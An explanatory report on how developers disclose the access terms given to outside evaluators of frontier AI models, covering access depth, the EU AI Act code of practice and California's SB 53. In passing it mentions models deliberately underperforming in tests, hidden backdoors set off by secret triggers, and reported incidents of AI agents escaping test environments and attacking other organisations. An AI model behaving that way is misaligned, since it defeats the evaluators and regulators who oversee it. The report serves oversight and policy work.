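# Public disclosure of the terms on which outside evaluators tested an AI model

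## What access terms are and who needs to know them

Companies that develop the most capable AI models often let external evaluators test them before or after release. An external evaluator is a private or governmental organisation that tests a model it did not develop. The access terms are the conditions of the test: which version of the model the evaluator tested, how much of the system it could inspect, what the developer told it, how much time and computing power it had, and what it may publish. The developer largely sets these terms. Disclosing them publicly lets people who took no part in the test judge how much weight to give its results.

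Suppose two external evaluators test whether the same model can help someone make a biological weapon, and both report that they found no dangerous capability. The first evaluator had four days with the public version. The second evaluator had a month with a helpful-only version, which the developer trained to comply with requests without the usual refusals, and could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a model to describe its testing and safeguards. The system card for this model could report both findings with the same sentence, saying that external testers found no dangerous capability.

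Each finding is a null result, in which the evaluator did not find the capability or behaviour it looked for. The model may lack it, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Without the access terms, a reader has little way to tell which.

The first evaluator's result shows that the public product, with its safeguards, held up against whatever a team managed to try in four days. It does not show whether the underlying model has the capability. A model that refuses to answer a question may look much like one that cannot answer it, and someone who later gets around the refusals may find the ability intact. Four days is also very short. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, describes the tests that fit into a few days as automated ones. The institute has low confidence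 that these reach a model's most advanced capabilities. Its deepest tier of testing, with full expert probing and sometimes trials with human participants, takes several weeks.

The second result is stronger evidence that the capability is absent, or at least hard for a team of that skill to reach. Refusals no longer explain the failure, the chain of thought gives the evaluator a chance to notice a model that is deliberately underperforming, and a month is long enough to repair a broken test and run it again. The result still doesn't certify that the model is safe. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for independent tests to do that, and acknowledged that its own methods were far from showing the most that a motivated attacker could get out of a model. The second result also tells a reader almost nothing about the safeguards on the public version, because the evaluator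 worked on a version without them. Someone deciding whether to rely on the released product would want both tests, and would want to know which result came from which test.

Much of the difference between the two is due to elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to show its full ability. The AI Security Institute lists the usual methods: rewording prompts, adjusting text-generation settings, training the model further on a narrow task (fine-tuning), breaking its safeguards, and building software around it so that it can use tools or check its own work. Access terms limit how far an evaluator can use these methods. Even a skilled evaluator cannot fine-tune a model without a fine-tuning interface, and one whose account has a low query limit cannot repeat a test often enough to trust the result.

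### How far into the model an evaluator can see

The common terms for depth of access are black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see part of what happens in between, such as the chain of thought or the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and activations (the values the model computes as it runs).

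The shorthand is not fully settled. Two papers published in January 2026 define it, but they classify several important items differently: *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| What the evaluator gets | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
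|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Black-box | Black-box |
| Chain of thought | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Helpful-only version | "Outside-the-box", a separate category | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning | "Outside-the-box" if custom | Grey-box on the evaluator's own data, white-box with a custom training objective |
| Full activations | White-box | White-box |

So an evaluator with a helpful-only version of the model and its chain of thought, like the second one in the example, had black-box access under one scheme and well beyond black-box access under the other. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has called for a single shared vocabulary in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Until one exists, whoever drafts a disclosure should list each item of access and treat labels such as "black-box"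 as a summary at most.

Depth of access is only part of the matter. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate, and argue that one does not make up for another. A large file of internal documents is of little use to an evaluator who has three days to read it. An evaluator who knows everything about the training data may still miss a hidden backdoor (a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off) if they can see only the model's outputs.

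### The organisations that do the testing

Non-profits do much of the best-known outside evaluation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete by itself, and SecureBio tests for biological risk. Companies also evaluate models for developers. Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, is preparing to do so for Anthropic, which develops Claude. The remaining evaluators are government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which can draw on national-security expertise that private evaluators lack.

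Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI safety. Most of these organisations depend on the same few developers for access, which gives each developer considerable bargaining power over the terms.

### Why the terms are usually unknown

Outside evaluators mostly get access at the developer's discretion. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' practice as assessment "where appropriate", and the developer generally judges what is appropriate. Even a government can be refused access, and the UK institute's access still depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test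 the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the models from British testers until a US review was done, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By October, the British AI minister had announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely.

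A developer that does grant access sets the terms in a contract. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke and confidential, "with terms rarely visible to regulators or the public". *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes illustrative excerpts from OpenAI's own contracts. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and submits its publications to OpenAI for written approval. The excerpts define confidential information as including the evaluator's own work product and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement", so the evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to state the conditions under which it worked. OpenAI does give approval, and names reports by METR and others that were published after its review. But a reader who finds no access terms in an evaluator's report cannot tell whether the evaluator forgot them, thought them unimportant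 or was not allowed to publish them.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information that malicious actors could use, and commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training. These reasons apply far more to what an evaluator learns than to the terms of its access. A competitor or terrorist would have no obvious use for the fact that a team had five days with the public version. There are exceptions, such as exactly which safety filter the developer switched off and how, but a drafter can usually describe these in general words. Brundage and colleagues also accept that some details are hazardous to publish, but hold that such hazards don't come close to explaining all the current gaps.

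In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR employee-like access, and disclosed the outline of the arrangement. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. Such access is still unusual. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluations to date have consisted of testing saved versions of a model through a remote interface.

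### The public, the regulator and other evaluators

People outside the industry need the terms to decide how much a safety claim should reassure them. They include journalists and ordinary users, as well as businesses, insurers and investors with money at stake. They cannot check the test themselves, so they need a plain account of what it covered. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to specify the configuration they tested and report limitations and possible errors, while withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil future tests. A few sentences can cover most of this, provided they state which evaluator each condition applied to.

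For OpenAI's GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the longest continuous access any external evaluator had was between two and three weeks, and that the deepest access included a helpful-only or base model with no filters. This is much more than most readers learn about a test, but both entries are maxima across a list of evaluators. Readers can't tell from these entries alone whether the evaluator with the longest access also had the unfiltered model, or whether one group had three weeks with the ordinary product and another had a few days with the unfiltered model.

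Unlike the public, a regulator can demand details that a developer has left out. It can check the stated terms against a legal standard, ask for the contract, question the evaluator and see material too sensitive to publish. It can also compare developers and notice, for example, that one of them always hands over its models a week before launch. The European Union relies on this route. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a transparency report that anyone can read. The two routes suit different details. For example, a developer may reasonably give a regulator the exact configuration of a disabled filter and tell the public only that the filter was off.

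Other evaluators use the same disclosure to work out whether they can repeat the test and, if their own results contradict it, whether the method or the model differed. They need details most readers would skip, such as the exact model version, the query limits and whether anything changed during the test. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have swapped in weaker versions under heavy load without notice, and that updates during a test have invalidated earlier results. Published terms also help evaluators negotiate access. An evaluator that knows a developer has already shown someone else the chain of thought can ask for the same, and the developer then has to explain a refusal.

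### Disclosing the terms and requiring better ones

A developer can fully disclose its access terms even when it gave the evaluator very little access. Suppose it writes that one evaluator had the public version for three days, with the normal filters on and no access to the chain of thought or internal documents. That disclosure is nearly faultless, but the test is a poor basis for saying that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and readers can tell only because the developer was candid. Another developer may give an evaluator weeks of deep access and then mention only "external testing" in half a line. That test may have been excellent, but outsiders cannot tell from the disclosure.

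Anthropic disclosed in its system card that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors could report the length of the test because of this disclosure. The EU code regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic would look better on this point if it had left the length out, so any scheme that relies on voluntary disclosure gives developers a reason to omit short testing periods.

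Anyone grading such a document should therefore judge separately whether the account of the terms is complete and specific enough to interpret the result, and whether the terms were good enough to support the developer's claim. The second judgement needs a standard from outside the document. The EU code provides one by requiring "appropriate" access, though it defines the word loosely. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has drawn up its own minimum operating conditions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. If Apollo is right, an honest description of shallow access will not fix that problem, but it would at least stop readers from mistaking a shallow test for a deep one.

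Another limit of disclosing terms is that it covers only tests that took place. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a letter saying that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. A list of the terms given to each evaluator would have had no entry for the institute. To cover such cases, a disclosure has to name the evaluators who asked for access and did not get it, or those evaluators have to be free to say so themselves.

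## Reporting access terms to the EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act gives little detail on how to test for these risks, and a voluntary code of practice fills much of the gap. The code came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, according to the European Commission's download page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The rules on external evaluators are in the safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

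A developer that signs the code (a signatory) sends the AI Office a safety and security report, called the Model Report, for each covered model. The report must describe the access the signatory's evaluators had. Following the chapter helps a signatory show that it complies with the Act, but under the chapter's terms this is not conclusive evidence.

### When a signatory needs an external evaluator

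A signatory's own teams must test the model before release, and by default Appendix 3.5 requires qualified external evaluators to test it too. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a signatory that has brought in a cybersecurity firm still needs an external test for biological risk. Every signatory's list of systemic risks includes these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or senior decision-makers.

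One of the two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. A company's strongest new model will seldom meet the benchmark condition, so the exemption mostly suits smaller or cheaper versions of models already on sale.

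The exemption can let a new model skip external testing even if the reference model was never externally tested. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out can serve as the reference if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The signatory has to justify the comparison in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least see when this has happened.

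The other exemption is for a signatory that looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. Few people do this work, so some genuine searches could fail. The signatory must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

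Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see. An evaluator is "independent external" if it does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for management, and reaches its conclusions free of the signatory's control. The definition leaves open whether a fee for the test amounts to financial dependence. The AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and presented the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

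It is debatable whether the AI Act requires outside testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act requires the use of external experts to test a very capable model. The Act's wording is weaker, since Recital 114, which the chapter cites as a legal basis, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The code makes external testing the default, with two exceptions. A signatory has therefore accepted more than the recital clearly requires, while a developer that has not signed could argue that its internal tests were enough.

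The argument for the default is that a company testing its own product has an interest in the result, and "as appropriate" would let that company decide when outsiders are needed. The arguments against it are that there are few qualified evaluators and that each additional team with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. The exemption for developers who search for qualified evaluators and fail to find them addresses the shortage, and the chapter's security requirements address leaks. Neither objection seems strong enough to justify leaving the choice entirely to the developer.

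### What the evaluator must receive

Appendix 3.4 covers evaluation teams in general, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to external evaluators. They should receive adequate amounts of the following:

- **Access.** This includes, as appropriate, activations, gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output), logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) and the chain of thought. It also includes the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.
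- **Information.** Evaluators get model specifications, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), as well as relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- **Time.** Evaluators need long enough to design or adapt the tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. The chapter's example is at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most risks and methods.
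- **Other resources.** These are computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The signatory may rely on an external evaluator's assurance that its staffing is adequate.

A signatory can withhold activations if it can argue that the test did not need them, because "as appropriate" qualifies the list of technical items and the chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Without that qualifier, the list would suggest that every evaluator should get activations and gradients, since the glossary treats a list introduced by "including" as a minimum. The helpful-only version comes after the list, and it is unclear whether the qualifier also covers it. A cautious signatory would provide this version or explain why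 it did not.

The figure of 20 business days is also an example. An evaluator who reruns an established automated test may need less time, and one who develops a new method may need more. Still, a signatory that allowed five days for a test of biological risk should give a reason, because five days is far below the only figure in the text.

Appendix 3.2 gives a firmer way to judge whether access was adequate, because external evaluations must meet it too. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant malicious users could achieve. The methods it names include fine-tuning, better prompts, additional tools, and changes to rate limits and to the computing power a model uses while answering. If a plausible attacker could fine-tune the model and the evaluator could not, the access was probably too shallow for the test the chapter requires. Comparing the evaluator's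 access with an attacker's is more useful to a drafter than asking whether the access was "grey-box". Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors have also proposed a way to map access levels to the code.

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for finding systemic risks that tests through an API, a remote interface to the model, would miss. The chapter does not require such access for every test. It also obliges signatories to weigh the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions, including background checks on anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights. A developer could use these provisions to refuse almost any request for access, so a developer that refuses on security grounds should name what it withheld and explain why no safer arrangement would have worked.

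Evaluators also need to protect their test questions, because a developer that stored them could learn what the next test will contain, or even train a model on it. Appendix 3.5 bars signatories from undermining a test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more broadly that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust if evaluators lack privacy. A description of access should therefore also state whether the developer could see the test as it ran.

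### What goes into the Model Report

Several measures require information about external evaluators. In some cases, a signatory can first send the AI Office a shorter interim report and provide most of this information later.

| Measure | What the signatory reports | Required in an interim report? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2(3) | Whether and how external evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed | Yes |
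| 7.3(1)(g) | The access and other resources given to internal teams and to external evaluators | No |
| 7.4(1) | Any available reports by the external evaluators | No |
| 7.4(2) | If there was no external evaluator, why an exemption applied | No |
| 7.4(3) | If there was one, why the signatory chose it, based on the qualification criteria | No |

The central duty is Measure 7.3(1)(g), which requires "a description of the access and other resources provided" but does not list what the description must include. Appendix 3.5 refers to "access, information, time, and other resources", so the natural reading is that the description should cover all four. Stating that evaluators "received adequate access" would only repeat the standard. The AI Office needs to know what each evaluator received, for which risk and for how long.

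The lack of a fixed format goes back at least to the drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, and its drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. They had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Without a fixed format, signatories can report tests that don't fit a standard form, but they can also easily omit an unflattering detail without leaving a visible blank.

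The measure also covers internal teams, so the AI Office can compare their access with that of external evaluators, which outsiders can rarely do. Suppose the developer's own team had the helpful-only version for two months and the external evaluator had the public version for a week. Each description might look reasonable alone, but an office that had both could ask why the external evaluator got so much less.

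Other parts of the Model Report help the AI Office check the description. The signatory must explain how it elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the report describes a helpful-only version but the samples are full of refusals, the samples contradict the description. The AI Office can also request more samples.

Alternatively, when the signatory supplies the Model Report, it can arrange for the evaluators to describe their access directly to the AI Office. The signatory must still make sure that they do so, and their contract cannot forbid it. A contract with terms as restrictive as those in OpenAI's published excerpts would need a clause allowing disclosure to the AI Office.

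The reporting requirements protect the description of access from gaps better than they protect the evaluator's own findings. Measure 7.4 requires signatories to include evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and evaluators keep control over publication. The developer may have written those obligations itself. The AI Office could then receive a full account of an evaluator's access but no report from the evaluator. Measure 7.2(3) partly makes up for this by requiring the developer to explain whether and how the evaluator's input affected its decision, though the developer may present the decision more favorably than the evaluator would have.

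Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory may redact only what national security laws require, so it may not redact trade secrets, although smaller companies may give less detail. The signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory immediately sends an interim report. The interim report must cover the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not describe the evaluators' access. So for about three weeks after a launch, the AI Office may know that an external evaluator's null result supported the release but not know, for example, that the evaluator had only four days to test the model.

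Signatories must generally provide an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months. A signatory can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if the signatory will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Each updated report must include current information on external evaluators and a log of what changed and why.

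### What reaches the public

All of this goes to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must contain high-level descriptions of the results of the risk assessment and of the safety and security measures, but the measure does not list access terms. A signatory could report a null result without saying how long the test lasted and still meet the measure's express requirements. Signatories need not publish a summary at all for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

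There are good reasons to keep part of the report confidential. A full description might reveal how evaluators connected to an unreleased model, which security checks they passed and which safeguards the developer switched off for them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) presents outside assessment as indispensable but devotes a section to the threats that remote evaluations create and the safeguards they need. Companies may also be more candid with a regulator that has to protect their secrets. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what signatories send under the chapter. Without those rules, it would be much harder to demand reports with almost no redactions.

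These reasons justify removing some details from the published summary, and Measure 10.2 allows removals that keep safety and security measures effective or protect sensitive commercial information. But those purposes would rarely cover the fact that an evaluator had 12 business days with the public version of a model. Keeping access terms confidential also leaves the AI Office as the only reader who can notice that a test was too short.

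The AI Office could narrow this gap without rewriting the code. The chapter's recitals call for interpreting it in a way that helps assess and reduce systemic risk. A null result from an outside evaluator is hard to assess without the access terms, so publishing them is arguably "necessary" under Measure 10.2. A signatory could answer that the measure lists the required contents and that access is not among them. Based on the text alone, the signatory's reading is easier to defend.

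Signatories are free to disclose more, and Measure 7.7 mentions a publicly accessible link as one way to give the AI Office the Model Report. It may be simplest to write the description of access so that most of it can go straight into the public summary, with sensitive details in an annex for the AI Office.

### Evaluators who test after release

Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers monitoring once a model is on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to its chain of thought if available, and to a matching version with the fewest safety measures. The same exemption for similarly safe or safer models applies. Signatories may provide access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by making the weights publicly available for download.

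Evaluators can apply for this access, and signatories must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. A signatory may set stricter criteria for the version with fewer safeguards than for the released version. A rejected applicant can check the refusal against the published criteria, but the measure does not require the signatory to publish whom it rejected or why.

The measure also bars signatories from taking legal or technical action against evaluators in retaliation for their testing or for publishing their findings. A signatory could not, for instance, sue an evaluator or close its account over an embarrassing result. The protection does not cover evaluators who intentionally disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public, or threaten anyone with their findings. To be protected, evaluators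 must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must bar the signatory from delaying or blocking publication of findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. A longer delay is allowed only where exceptionally necessary, and the chapter gives the example of a disclosure that would materially increase the systemic risk. A newly discovered way to get weapons instructions out of a model might qualify until the developer has fixed it, but embarrassment or a coming product launch would not.

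Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent guarantee for evaluators who test before release, so their contracts may restrict publication for much longer. By contrast, the reporting duty in Measure 7.3(1)(g) covers evaluators who work under Appendix 3.5, and the chapter has no matching requirement to describe the access of those who test under Measure 3.5. The protection against retaliation refers to "findings". A developer could argue that contract terms are not findings, so an evaluator who also wants to publish its access terms should have that agreed in writing.

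### Enforcement since August 2026

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the 21 are smaller companies, and the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few that provide the most advanced models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only this chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A developer that has not signed the code must still comply with the Act if its models fall under it, but it has not committed to sending a Model Report in the form described here.

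Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If the Office doubts that a developer gave its evaluators enough access, it can have the test repeated under access terms it sets itself.

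So far the Commission has relied on requests for information. It sent the first formal ones in late August, and one set covered independent external evaluations along with safety, security and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company could therefore be fined for giving a false account of an evaluator's access, even if the test itself was adequate. Virkkunen later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

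ECO reported that by 9 November the companies had replied to the first requests and the AI Office was analysing their answers about their use of external experts. By then the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, about incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step, which formal investigations might follow, though some news reports already called the further questions an investigation. She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, which suggests that it cannot yet rely on developers to report every incident.

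An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised the same concern. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. Descriptions of evaluators' access also depend on the developer's word, unless the evaluators send their own.

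The Act's reach before a model is on sale is also disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules will not apply during testing, but will apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The duty to send a Model Report is tied to placing a model on the market, so if a developer lets outsiders test a model but never releases it in the EU, the AI Office may never receive a description of the outsiders' access.

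Signatories have had little practical help with the wording. The Commission's page offers a form for the code's transparency chapter but lists no Model Report template for the safety and security chapter. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an unofficial draft, written as if by an imaginary developer, with headings for external assessors and the contents of Model Reports. The AI Office has since begun seeking expert input on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If signatories adopt embedded evaluations, a description of access will have to cover the staff, documents and internal systems that evaluators could reach, as well as the model.

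## Reporting to the public under California and other US state laws

Under the EU code, a regulator receives a fairly full description of evaluators' access, but little of it reaches the public. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, instead requires the largest developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, but on outside testing the report need only summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish how long evaluators had the model, how much access they got and what the developer had forbidden them to disclose.

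The act became law on 29 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)* lists 1 January 2026 as its effective date. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

### Who must report, and when

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those the developer used for later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

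Only large frontier developers have to report on external evaluators. Other frontier developers publish a shorter report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. So a company with revenue of $400 million in 2026 could release a model in 2027 that matches the best on the market without publishing anything about outside testing.

The report is due by the time the developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so a pre-release test does not require a report. A model that never leaves the company doesn't require one either. For such a model, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries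 of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

The act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been. Unlike the EU code, the act has no rule on updating a report after launch, so an external test that ends two weeks after the release may never appear in a report.

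### What the eight words require

The California duty does not include naming the evaluators. The text also does not mention the version of the model they tested, the depth of their access, the length of the test or the publication terms.

Some law firms' paraphrases make the duty look narrower or broader than it is. DLA Piper (2025) keeps the statutory wording. ZwillGen writes that developers disclose "whether third-party evaluators were involved", which a simple yes would satisfy. The statute's word "extent" must mean more than that, or the legislature would have had no reason to use it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists "third-party evaluations" among the things a report summarises, which suggests that the report must include the evaluators' findings.

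That broader reading has some basis. Another item in the same list requires the developer to summarize the results of risk assessments it conducted under its framework. If the framework treats external tests as part of those assessments, the test results arguably belong in the report. A developer that keeps external tests outside its framework could argue that it has to report only the extent of the evaluators' involvement.

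A developer could reasonably say that "extent" means how many evaluators took part and which risks they covered. The state's Attorney General could answer that three days with the public version and two months with a helpful-only version are different extents of involvement, so a summary that hides the difference is incomplete. Courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature called in its findings for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the legislature had before it a clause that expressly covered the time and extent of access, and it enacted a shorter one. A court could easily conclude that the legislature meant to leave those details out, so the developer's reading seems more likely to win.

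The act does not define "third-party evaluators", and people in the field disagree about who counts. The governor's expert group, whose work preceded the bill, distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", whom the developer hires. A company that pays a firm to test its model could report third-party involvement under the act even though the group would have called that firm a second party.

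The neighbouring items also limit what the evaluators must have been "involved" in, because they concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An external test of whether a model helps a human hacker may therefore fall outside the duty. The EU code counts large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk regardless of human oversight.

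### The provisions around the duty

A large frontier developer must also publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must include the developer's approach to using third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. Third-party evaluations are not compulsory, and a framework that explained why the developer uses no external evaluators would arguably meet this requirement. Glassman could give the opposite impression in *California’s SB 53* by describing the framework as covering, among other things, how the developer "adheres to" third-party evaluations.

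The framework can still strengthen the reporting duty. A large developer must comply with its own framework and summarise in its transparency report the steps it took to do so for the model in question. If a developer promises in its framework to give external evaluators at least 20 business days with a helpful-only version, it must keep that promise and summarise how it did, which would bring access terms into the public report. However, a cautious legal department will advise against promising anything so specific. If the developer later weakens the promise, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

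The act bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, wherever the developer makes them. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. A blog post that described a model as "extensively tested by independent experts" could violate the act if one team had used the public version for two days. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because the bar applies to statements, a developer that mentions a null result from external testing but omits the access terms is at risk only if the omission makes the statement misleading.

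A developer may redact its report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A confidentiality clause in an evaluator's contract is not a listed ground for redaction. These rules matter little for access terms, because developers do not have to publish those terms and can leave out details such as the length of a test without telling the reader.

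The report can be part of a larger document, such as a system card, so a developer can reuse the non-sensitive part of what it wrote for the EU AI Office.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. An evaluator may be the only outsider who knows that an entry about its work is misleading, but it cannot sue for the penalty, because only the Attorney General can. It also lacks the act's whistleblower protection, which covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

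### Two invented entries

Suppose that a large frontier developer releases a model called Larkspur 3. The first version of its entry on external evaluators is minimal:

> Third-party evaluators were involved to a limited extent in our assessment of catastrophic risks.

This entry arguably complies, because it addresses the required subject and gives a degree, "limited". But the Attorney General could object that it repeats the statute's phrase without summarising anything, since "limited" could describe one afternoon or one month. Stating how many evaluators took part and which risks they tested would make the entry much easier to defend. Even then, a reader could not tell how much weight to give a null result from those tests.

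The second version is full:

> Two external evaluators tested Larkspur 3 for catastrophic risks before release. Harrow Biosecurity tested whether the model could help with biological weapons from 2 to 27 March 2026 (20 business days). It had the release version and a helpful-only version, and could read the chain of thought but not inspect the weights. The Tern Institute spent five business days testing for loss of control. It had an earlier version with the normal safeguards on, and could not read the chain of thought. We paid Harrow but not Tern. Both may publish their findings after we check them for confidential information. We asked Harrow to remove one passage about how a safety filter works, and it agreed. No external evaluator tested for cyberattacks. One other organisation asked for access, and we declined.

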